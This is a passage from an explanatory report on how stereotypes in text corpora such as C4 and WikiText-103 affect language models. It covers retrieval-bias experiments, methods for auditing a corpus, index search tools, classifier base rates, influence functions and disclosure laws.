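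Zhang, Li and colleagues also had each model screen the documents for bias and discard those it flagged, unless they were essential to the answer. With Wikipedia and Contriever, this cut Llama 3 8B's agreement from 16.3% to 4.4%, slightly below its level without retrieval. Mistral's rose slightly, from 35.6% to 36.7%. The Llama result could mean that a few biased passages had caused the problem, or that Llama discarded nearly all the documents and so answered much as it would without retrieval.

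### Why both kinds of result can be true

In the experiments with purpose-written sentences, retrieved stereotypes made models more biased. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Parihar and Cheng also used, and its bias score more than doubled. The two results are compatible for several reasons.

A chunk of WikiText-103 about a chess tournament probably doesn't express a stereotype, unlike the documents in Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's stereotyped set. When those researchers mixed stereotyped sentences with sentences that reversed the stereotypes, Llama's score rose only slightly. Ordinary text should have even less effect in either direction, unless the search retrieves a page that states the stereotype.

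The tests also define bias differently. BBQ's ambiguous questions let a model answer that it can't tell, and much of the harm from retrieval came from models giving that answer less often. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, gave it for 66.9% of the ambiguous gender questions without retrieval but 45.5% when it retrieved stereotyped sentences. The fill-in-the-blank sentences offer no neutral option, so retrieval can't make a model guess more often than it already does.

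The researchers also gave their models different instructions. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala warned the models that the documents might contain stereotypes. Hu and colleagues, who found that even fair documents could make models less fair, told their models to answer BBQ questions using the information in the documents. A model that follows the second instruction will rely more on the documents, whatever they contain.

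Parihar and Cheng's passages are longer and closer to what real systems retrieve, so their experiment gives better evidence about the overall effect of ordinary text, but not about its cause.

Both lines of research also draw on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, which supplied Parihar and Cheng's questions and almost a quarter of the gender sentences that Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala used as documents. Blodgett and colleagues showed that many of the supposed anti-stereotypes in those datasets don't reverse a stereotype.

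Wu and colleagues also retrieved from Wikipedia, but they measured which people a system picked as relevant, not whether it stereotyped them. Their results changed direction depending on the retriever and the question, so they don't support either side.

### An experiment that would decide

If Parihar and Cheng have kept the probabilities for each sentence, they could start without new model runs by counting how often Llama gave the stereotyped word a higher probability than the alternative, with and without retrieval. A smaller share with retrieval would mean that retrieval changed which word was more probable. If the share stayed the same while the gaps between the probabilities narrowed, the narrower gaps would explain the lower score.

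Because the explanations predict different results, researchers could look for the cause by giving the same model the same sentences under four conditions: no passages, the five closest passages, five random passages of the same length from the same corpus, and the five closest passages that don't express a stereotype. Every condition would use the same instructions and include each sentence twice, once with the two words in each order.

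| Explanation for the lower score | Closest passages compared with random ones | How often the model prefers the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| The passages counteract stereotypes | closest passages lower the score more | less often |
| Extra text makes the model less sure | about the same | no change |
| The original prompts differed in wording | little effect from either | no change |

Someone would also have to rate the passages, which GPT-4o could do, as it did for Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's single sentences. On 60 of those sentences, its ratings correlated at 0.69 on average with those of three people trained in linguistics, which is good enough to compare large groups of passages but not to judge one. The rating scale gives only 1 point out of 3 to a sentence that quotes a stereotype or reports it as history, so it partly accounts for text that doesn't endorse the stereotype. A 250-word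 passage is harder to rate because it can state a stereotype in its first line and reject it in its last.

The experiment should use several random samples of C4, and ideally all of it. The full corpus is 200 times as large as the sample Parihar and Cheng searched, so the five closest passages would match each sentence much more closely. For a sentence about women drivers, a small sample might return an advertisement for a driving school, while the full corpus probably contains pages that repeat the stereotype and others that debunk it. We therefore don't yet know whether retrieval from all of C4 would raise or lower a model's bias.

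## How to audit a corpus for stereotypes

There seems to be no published audit of how C4 portrays old people, disabled people or Indian castes, and WikiText-103 has never had a full audit of any kind. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether C4 portrays old people as bad with technology. The work has eight steps:

1. State a question that the results could answer with a no.
2. List the words that refer to the group.
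3. Draw a random sample of the passages that contain them.
4. Count the words that appear nearby.
5. Read some of the passages.
6. Classify the rest with software.
7. Compare the results with a baseline.
8. Report what the filters removed as well as what remains.

Dodge and colleagues did much of this for C4, but they don't report reading the paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab", so it is still unknown how many of those paragraphs express a stereotype.

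### The question and the word list

An audit needs a question specific enough to test, such as "Among passages that mention an old person and a device, what share states or implies that old people can't use it, and how does that compare with passages about young people?" The question "Is C4 biased against old people?" is too vague, because C4 might rarely mention old people, describe them in a negative tone, tie them to a few roles, or accurately reflect that fewer of them use computers, and each possibility needs a different method.

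The choice of search terms determines which people the audit finds. "Old" and "black" caused problems in earlier counts because they often describe things rather than people. A search for "senior" finds managers, a search for "elderly" probably finds a lot of text about illness and care, and "straight" also describes lines, hair and poker hands. Writers also seldom label heterosexual people, so the passages that use "straight" in this sense are mostly about sexuality. An auditor who compares them with passages containing "gay" is comparing two unusual sets of text.

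Many passages about a group contain none of the usual terms for it. A search for "elderly" or "pensioner" will miss a story about Margaret, 82, who keeps locking herself out of her tablet. Searching for women's first names can find more passages about women, and surnames can hint at caste or ethnicity, but both methods mislabel many people.

To check how accurate a word list is, the auditor can read 100 search results for each term, count how many refer to a member of the group, and drop the terms with low counts. To estimate how many people the list misses, the auditor can take random pages, mark every old person mentioned by hand, and calculate what share of them the list would have found.

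### Sampling and counting

A random sample of pages can consist largely of the same text. Elazar and colleagues found that when a corpus has unusually many documents of one length, they are often near-identical pages that a website generated from a template. One of the most common ten-token phrases in C4 comes from a standard blog notice about following the responses to a post.

An auditor can limit the number of pages counted from each website, but this changes what the count measures. A model trains on every copy of a dating advertisement, so a count of all pages is closer to its training data. A count with one page per website better indicates how many different writers describe a group in a certain way. Reporting both would show how much a few large sites affect the result.

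The sample also has to be big enough. If 0.5% of passages express a stereotype, a random sample of 400 will contain two of them on average, and about one in seven such samples will contain none. If readers find eight in a sample of 400, the true share could plausibly be between 1% and 4%.

Counting nearby words takes so little computation that an auditor can cover the whole corpus, reporting either percentages or pointwise mutual information, the measure Dodge and colleagues used for the banned-word list. The results depend on how near the words must be and which words the auditor counts, as the three different gaps between "Jewish" and "Arab" showed. An auditor should therefore choose the word lists before seeing any results, use more than one, and publish the results for all of them.

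### Reading

Someone has to read some of the passages, because a stereotype and its rebuttal can produce the same word counts. Readers need separate labels for passages that assert a stereotype, report that someone else holds it, argue against it, or merely contain the words. They also need the surrounding text, where the writer may reject a quoted claim.

At least two people should label the same passages independently, and the report should include how often they agree. The readers who judged whether C4 texts reinforce stereotypes about Black Americans agreed no better than chance. If agreement is that low in a trial with 50 passages, the auditor should rewrite the definitions and try again with new passages. Some readers should belong to the group in question, since they may notice stereotypes that outsiders miss.

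### Baselines and deleted text

Suppose 10% of the passages in C4 about old people and devices show someone failing to use one. This number means little without the figure for young people. The auditor could also compare it with passages about old people in a different corpus, to see whether C4 is unusual, and with surveys of how many old people use the internet, to see whether the text exaggerates a real difference.

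The subject of a page can distort any of these comparisons. If C4 mentions old people mainly in articles about care homes, they will look frail next to young people in articles about universities. Comparing pages on the same subject reduces this problem, as matching women's biographies with similar men's did for Wikipedia. Comparisons between countries need extra care because attempts to infer the regions of FineWeb pages from their web addresses were unreliable.

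The last step is unusually easy with C4. Dodge and colleagues released it at three stages of cleaning, so an auditor can run the same counts on each version. For example, the banned-word list contains "sex", so the filter probably removed articles about sexual health in later life. As a result, C4 may portray old people as less interested in sex than the web did. For most newer corpora, outsiders would have to obtain the original crawl and repeat the filtering.

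### Search tools

Several public tools search large training corpora.

- What's In My Big Data is Elazar and colleagues' software for counting and searching. They used it for 16 analyses of ten corpora, including C4.
- Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine for exact phrases of any length. It covers C4, Dolma, the Pile and RedPajama.
- Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, describe a more compact version. It covers 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.
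- Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, describe a search engine for the 1.6-terabyte multilingual corpus behind BLOOM, an open model. It offers both exact and approximate ("fuzzy") search.
- Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds passages in a model's training data with the same wording as its answer. It works for OLMo models, whose training data is public.

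| Question | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| Which websites supply the text, and how much of it is duplicate? | What's In My Big Data |
| How often does "the nurse said she" occur in C4? | infini-gram |
| Does a phrase occur in a recent web crawl? | infini-gram mini |
| Does BLOOM's corpus contain text similar to this? | ROOTS search tool |
| Where does a phrase in this OLMo answer also appear? | OLMoTrace |

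An auditor could use infini-gram to replace the invented pronoun counts given earlier for nurses and plumbers with real counts from C4. The real counts would still include sentences such as "The nurse said she could go home", where "she" may refer to the patient.

None of these projects lists WikiText-103 among its corpora, but with only 28,475 training articles, it is small enough to search on a laptop. An auditor could identify every biography by matching the article titles with Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia that records many people's gender, and then calculate what share of the biographies are about women.

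### How an index counts a phrase

Infini-gram sorts the text in advance because reading through 5 trillion tokens for every search would take far too long. For example, if the corpus is "she is a nurse she is a pilot", the program makes eight suffixes and puts them in alphabetical order. A suffix is the text from one word to the end of the corpus.

| Row | Starting word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | a nurse she is a pilot |
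| 2 | 7 | a pilot |
| 3 | 2 | is a nurse she is a pilot |
| 4 | 6 | is a pilot |
| 5 | 4 | nurse she is a pilot |
| 6 | 8 | pilot |
| 7 | 1 | she is a nurse she is a pilot |
| 8 | 5 | she is a pilot |

The program stores only the second column, the suffix array, and looks up the words in the original text. All occurrences of a phrase are in consecutive rows. "She is a" begins rows 7 and 8, so it occurs twice. To find the first matching row, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. In a single sorted list of 5 trillion suffixes, this would take about 43 checks, and finding the last matching row would take about 43 more.

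Infini-gram indexes tokens instead of words. It needs seven bytes for each token, two for the token and five for its position in the text. An index of C4 therefore takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and one of WikiText-103 would take up less than a gigabyte. Liu and colleagues report that counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes under 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase is.

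Infini-gram mini uses a method from genetics that rearranges the text so that it compresses well and stores only some of the positions. The index is less than half the size of the text, but it is slower to search, and counting a very long phrase can take up to 25 seconds. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take one large machine 1,200 days, or 1,500 machines 19 hours.

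One search of indexed web text found up to 40% of the passages it checked from SQuAD, a test with questions about short passages. Auditors should run the same check for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. C4 predates both datasets, but a crawl from 2025 may contain copies of them. Those copies would look like more than a thousand stereotypes, although nobody on those pages asserts them.

### Why exact searches miss paraphrases

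"Women are bad drivers", "ladies can't drive" and "never let your wife behind the wheel" express much the same belief, but an exact search for the first won't find the others. Counting one phrase therefore gives only a minimum for how often the belief appears.

*OLMoTrace* has the same limitation. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on copied code with some names changed. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than that method at ranking the true source near the top.

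An embedding search can find paraphrases because it compares meanings. But it ranks passages by similarity with no natural cutoff, so it doesn't give a count. Associations the embedding model has learned about social groups could also affect which passages the auditor sees.

### Detecting stereotypes with a language model

An auditor can use a language model to label millions of passages, far more than a person could read. But simply asking a model whether a sentence is stereotyped has worked poorly. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 was the most accurate model tested, at 65%.

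They instead had models answer narrower questions about a sentence's language. For "Women can't drive in the rain", the answers would be roughly these:

- Does the sentence name a social group? Yes, "women".
- Is the group's name a noun, and is it positive, negative or neutral? A neutral noun.
- Does the sentence refer to the whole group, part of it or one person? The whole group.
- Does it describe a lasting trait or one event? A lasting trait.
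- Does it give an explanation for the behavior? No.

The sentence "The woman ahead of us skidded because the road was icy" gets different answers to the last three questions. A formula combines the answers into a score for how strongly a sentence's language suggests a stereotype. The researchers set the formula's weights to match people's rankings of stereotyped sentences, and found that how broadly a sentence refers to the group mattered most.

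To test the method, two people labeled 100 stereotyped sentences from CrowS-Pairs, and their agreement was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Agreement is far lower when people judge whether a text reinforces stereotypes, probably because that leaves more room for opinion than questions about grammar. On average, GPT-4 answered 83% of these questions correctly and Llama 3.3 70B answered 81%. The models had more trouble with the connotation of a group's name, because they often judged the tone of the whole sentence instead.

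The 81% and 83% are accuracy rates for describing sentences, not for finding stereotypes. All 100 sentences contained stereotypes, so the test can't show how often the method would flag harmless text. The score also depends more on a sentence's form than on its truth. "Women live longer than men" makes a general claim about a lasting trait, but it is a fact about averages. "The secretary brought her boss his coffee" would score low, although many such sentences together link women with assisting. The researchers left out irony and negation, so a sentence that mocks a stereotype may score high.

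The later text-editing pipeline used a similar score, but its 134-sentence test was too small to measure how often the detector flags ordinary text by mistake, an error rate that matters a great deal when stereotypes are rare.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 0.5% of the passages in a corpus express a stereotype. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. For 100,000 passages, the results would be:

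| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not stereotyped | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,440 flagged passages, only 450 are stereotyped:

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.90}{0.005 \times 0.90 + 0.995 \times 0.02} \approx 0.18.$$

So 82% of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier makes few mistakes on either kind of passage. There are 199 harmless passages for every stereotyped one, and wrongly flagging 2% of them produces about four false flags per stereotyped passage. For nine in ten flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of the harmless passages.

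If a classifier flags 90% of stereotyped passages and 2% of harmless ones, an auditor who reports that 2.44% of the corpus is stereotyped because the classifier flagged that share overstates the true figure almost fivefold. When both rates are known, the auditor can correct the estimate: $(2.44 - 2)/(90 - 2) = 0.5\%$. But if the classifier really flags 2.3% of harmless passages, the corrected estimate falls to about 0.16%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 8,400 harmless passages, far more than most researchers label by hand.

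To compare groups, an audit also has to measure the classifier's error rates separately for each group, because unequal error rates can produce a large difference that doesn't exist in the corpus. Suppose 0.5% of the passages about Muslims and 0.5% of those about Buddhists are stereotyped, but more of the harmless passages about Muslims discuss violence, so the classifier wrongly flags 3% of them and only 1% of the harmless passages about Buddhists. It will then flag 3.4% of all passages about Muslims and 1.4% of all passages about Buddhists, although both groups are stereotyped equally often.

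A classifier is still useful for deciding what to read. In this example, 500 random passages would contain two or three stereotypes, while 500 flagged ones would contain about 92. The auditor can study the flagged passages in detail and randomly sample the unflagged ones to estimate what the classifier missed.

### Tracing an answer by its wording

To find the source of a stereotype in a model's answer, an auditor with access to the training data can first look for matching text. OLMoTrace searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an OLMo model and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. It works as follows:

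1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, meaning long stretches with rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to 10 documents for each, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, using BM25.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't mean the document caused the answer. The model might have written the same words without it, or learned the idea from documents with different wording.

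The second step also makes the tool poorly suited to most group associations. If a model calls every nurse "she", the relevant text is a string of very common words, such as "the nurse said she", and the tool will usually discard it in favor of rarer phrases. The tool is more useful for a distinctive claim found on only a few pages, such as a made-up statistic about immigrants.

### Influence functions

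The direct way to find out whether a document affected an answer is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every document in C4 would mean training 365 million models. An influence function estimates the result without retraining.

During training, each document pushes the model's weights in some direction. The method compares this push with the one that would make the answer more probable. If the two are similar, the document probably helped produce the answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

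$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $z$ is the training document, $z'$ is the answer, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model predicts a text better. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The matrix $H$ describes how the model's average loss curves around its current weights, which affects how far the weights would move if the document were missing. A large positive result means the answer would probably become less likely without the document.

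For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the score, which is rarely true of language models.

### Ten articles behind a biased score

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues trained word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models, on Simple English Wikipedia and on 20 years of New York Times articles. They measured whether science words were closer to male words and arts words to female ones, then estimated how much each article contributed to the difference.

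When the researchers removed sets of articles and retrained the embeddings, the actual changes in bias correlated almost perfectly with the estimates. In the Wikipedia corpus, removing the 10 articles chosen using these estimates cut the bias score by 40%, while removing 10 chosen by simple word counts cut it by 4%. In the newspaper corpus, removing the 1,000 articles that raised the score most (0.07% of the total) reversed the bias.

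The newspaper articles that raised the score most were mainly reports and obituaries about male scientists and engineers, along with a list of new members of an academy of sciences. They were not sexist, and deleting accurate obituaries would improve the score without making the newspaper fairer. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy was among those that lowered the score most.

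Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so an auditor who searched for the test words would have missed them. Many others contained "hers" or dealt with astronomy, because the test includes some rare words and a few documents can change a rare word's embedding substantially. The finding that so few articles matter is therefore partly a result of the test's sensitivity to rare words. Bias in common words such as "she" probably depends on far more of the text.

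### Influence functions on language models

The method has done much worse on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on several tasks, including labeling sentences with one of five emotions. They expected the most influential training example for a sentence to have the same emotion. For Llama 2, it did only 27% to 33% of the time, depending on the approximation. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the sentences found a match 88.5% of the time.

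This test assumes that a model learns most about a sad sentence from other sad sentences, though a joyful one could also help by showing the contrast. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method selected, the examples chosen by similarity gave better results on this task. On simple arithmetic problems, every method found examples of the same type at least 94% of the time.

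They suggest three causes. The approximations of $H$ lose most of the information in it, fine-tuning doesn't reach a clear minimum, and a change in weights is a poor measure of a change in behavior. In their experiments, training on harmful answers moved the weights the same distance as training on harmless ones, but only the harmful answers made the model comply with dangerous requests.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on all the text learned the pattern or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and a good method should rank those sentences highly.

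| What the model learned | Most influential sentences that contained it (best result) |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | 35% |

The percentages cover the 10 highest-ranked sentences for each test item. The result for "himself" is the most relevant to stereotypes because the model must match a pronoun to a person's gender. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related, such as one about a boy who hurt his knee, so the method didn't fail entirely. BM25, which only matches words, got 100% on this pattern. For facts, most of the highly ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects.

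Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns that a model could learn from a few identifiable sentences. The association between nurses and women is spread across a huge number of sentences, many of which never mention a nurse, so it would probably be harder to trace with influence functions.

Different attribution methods also rank documents differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into families that use gradients (as influence functions do), a model's internal states, a separate embedder or shared words. For most pairs of methods from different families, one method's scores predicted less than 65% of the time which of two documents the other would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%.

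The study doesn't show which method is right, but its results mean an auditor could keep trying methods until one traces the stereotype to a particular website, a risk that Schoenegger and Roth also mention. A claim that certain documents caused a stereotype needs support from at least two kinds of method, and ideally from retraining a model without those documents.

### Auditing a collection that a system searches

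To audit a retrieval system, the auditor should start by searching it with questions instead of sampling its documents. Suppose a collection of a million pages includes five that repeat a discredited ranking of countries by IQ. A random sample of 1,000 pages would have a 0.5% chance of including any of them, but a search for a country's average IQ might return them every time.

The auditor therefore needs a list of realistic queries, preferably from the system's logs. It should include questions that name a group, questions that don't ("What does a nurse do all day?"), and questions that assume a stereotype. For each query, the auditor records the retrieved passages and applies the same labels as before. Counting the relevant passages that the retriever left out also helps, because it shows whether a one-sided selection comes from the collection or from the ranking.

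The next step is to change something and compare the answers.

| Change | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Turn retrieval off | the retrieved text affected the answer |
| Replace a passage with a neutral one of the same length | that passage affected the answer |
| Swap the group named in the passage | the generator used what the passage says about the group |
| Swap the group named in the question | the system treats the groups differently |

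Tracing an answer to a passage in the prompt is much easier than tracing it to training text. Removing the passage takes seconds, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate its effect with an influence function. But the auditor has to remove every passage that makes the same claim, because otherwise the next one in the ranking will take its place.

If the system samples its answers at random, each version needs many runs. A harmful answer in 3 of 20 runs with a page and none of 20 without it could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 10 to 1 over the same number of runs probably would not be. The results apply only to the system tested. A new embedder or generator, or an updated collection, can change them, so operators should keep the queries and rerun them after each update.

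There seems to be no published audit of this kind for C4 or WikiText-103, because Parihar and Cheng didn't rate the passages their system retrieved.

### Documentation and disclosure

Much of an audit would be unnecessary if the creators of a corpus described it properly. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why and how they made it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Bender and Friedman's data statements, from the same year, focus on language, including who wrote the text and which language and variety they used.

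Documentation is hard to complete for web text because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, information about who wrote it is often unavailable. They recommend that corpus creators instead report which websites the text came from, what it contains (including some measurement of social bias) and what the filters removed. They also recommend a public place where others can report problems. Such documentation needs upkeep. For example, the searchable copy of C4 they put online in 2021 was due to stay up only until the end of that year.

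The law now requires some developers to disclose information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, companies name large public datasets and, for text they collected from the web themselves, list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since January 2026.

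Neither law requires a company to release the text or measure how it describes social groups, so the summaries won't reveal stereotypes directly, but auditors can use them to decide where to look. Anyone can search C4 if a summary names it, but if the summary names only Common Crawl, outsiders can't tell which pages about gay people or Muslims the company's filters removed before training.
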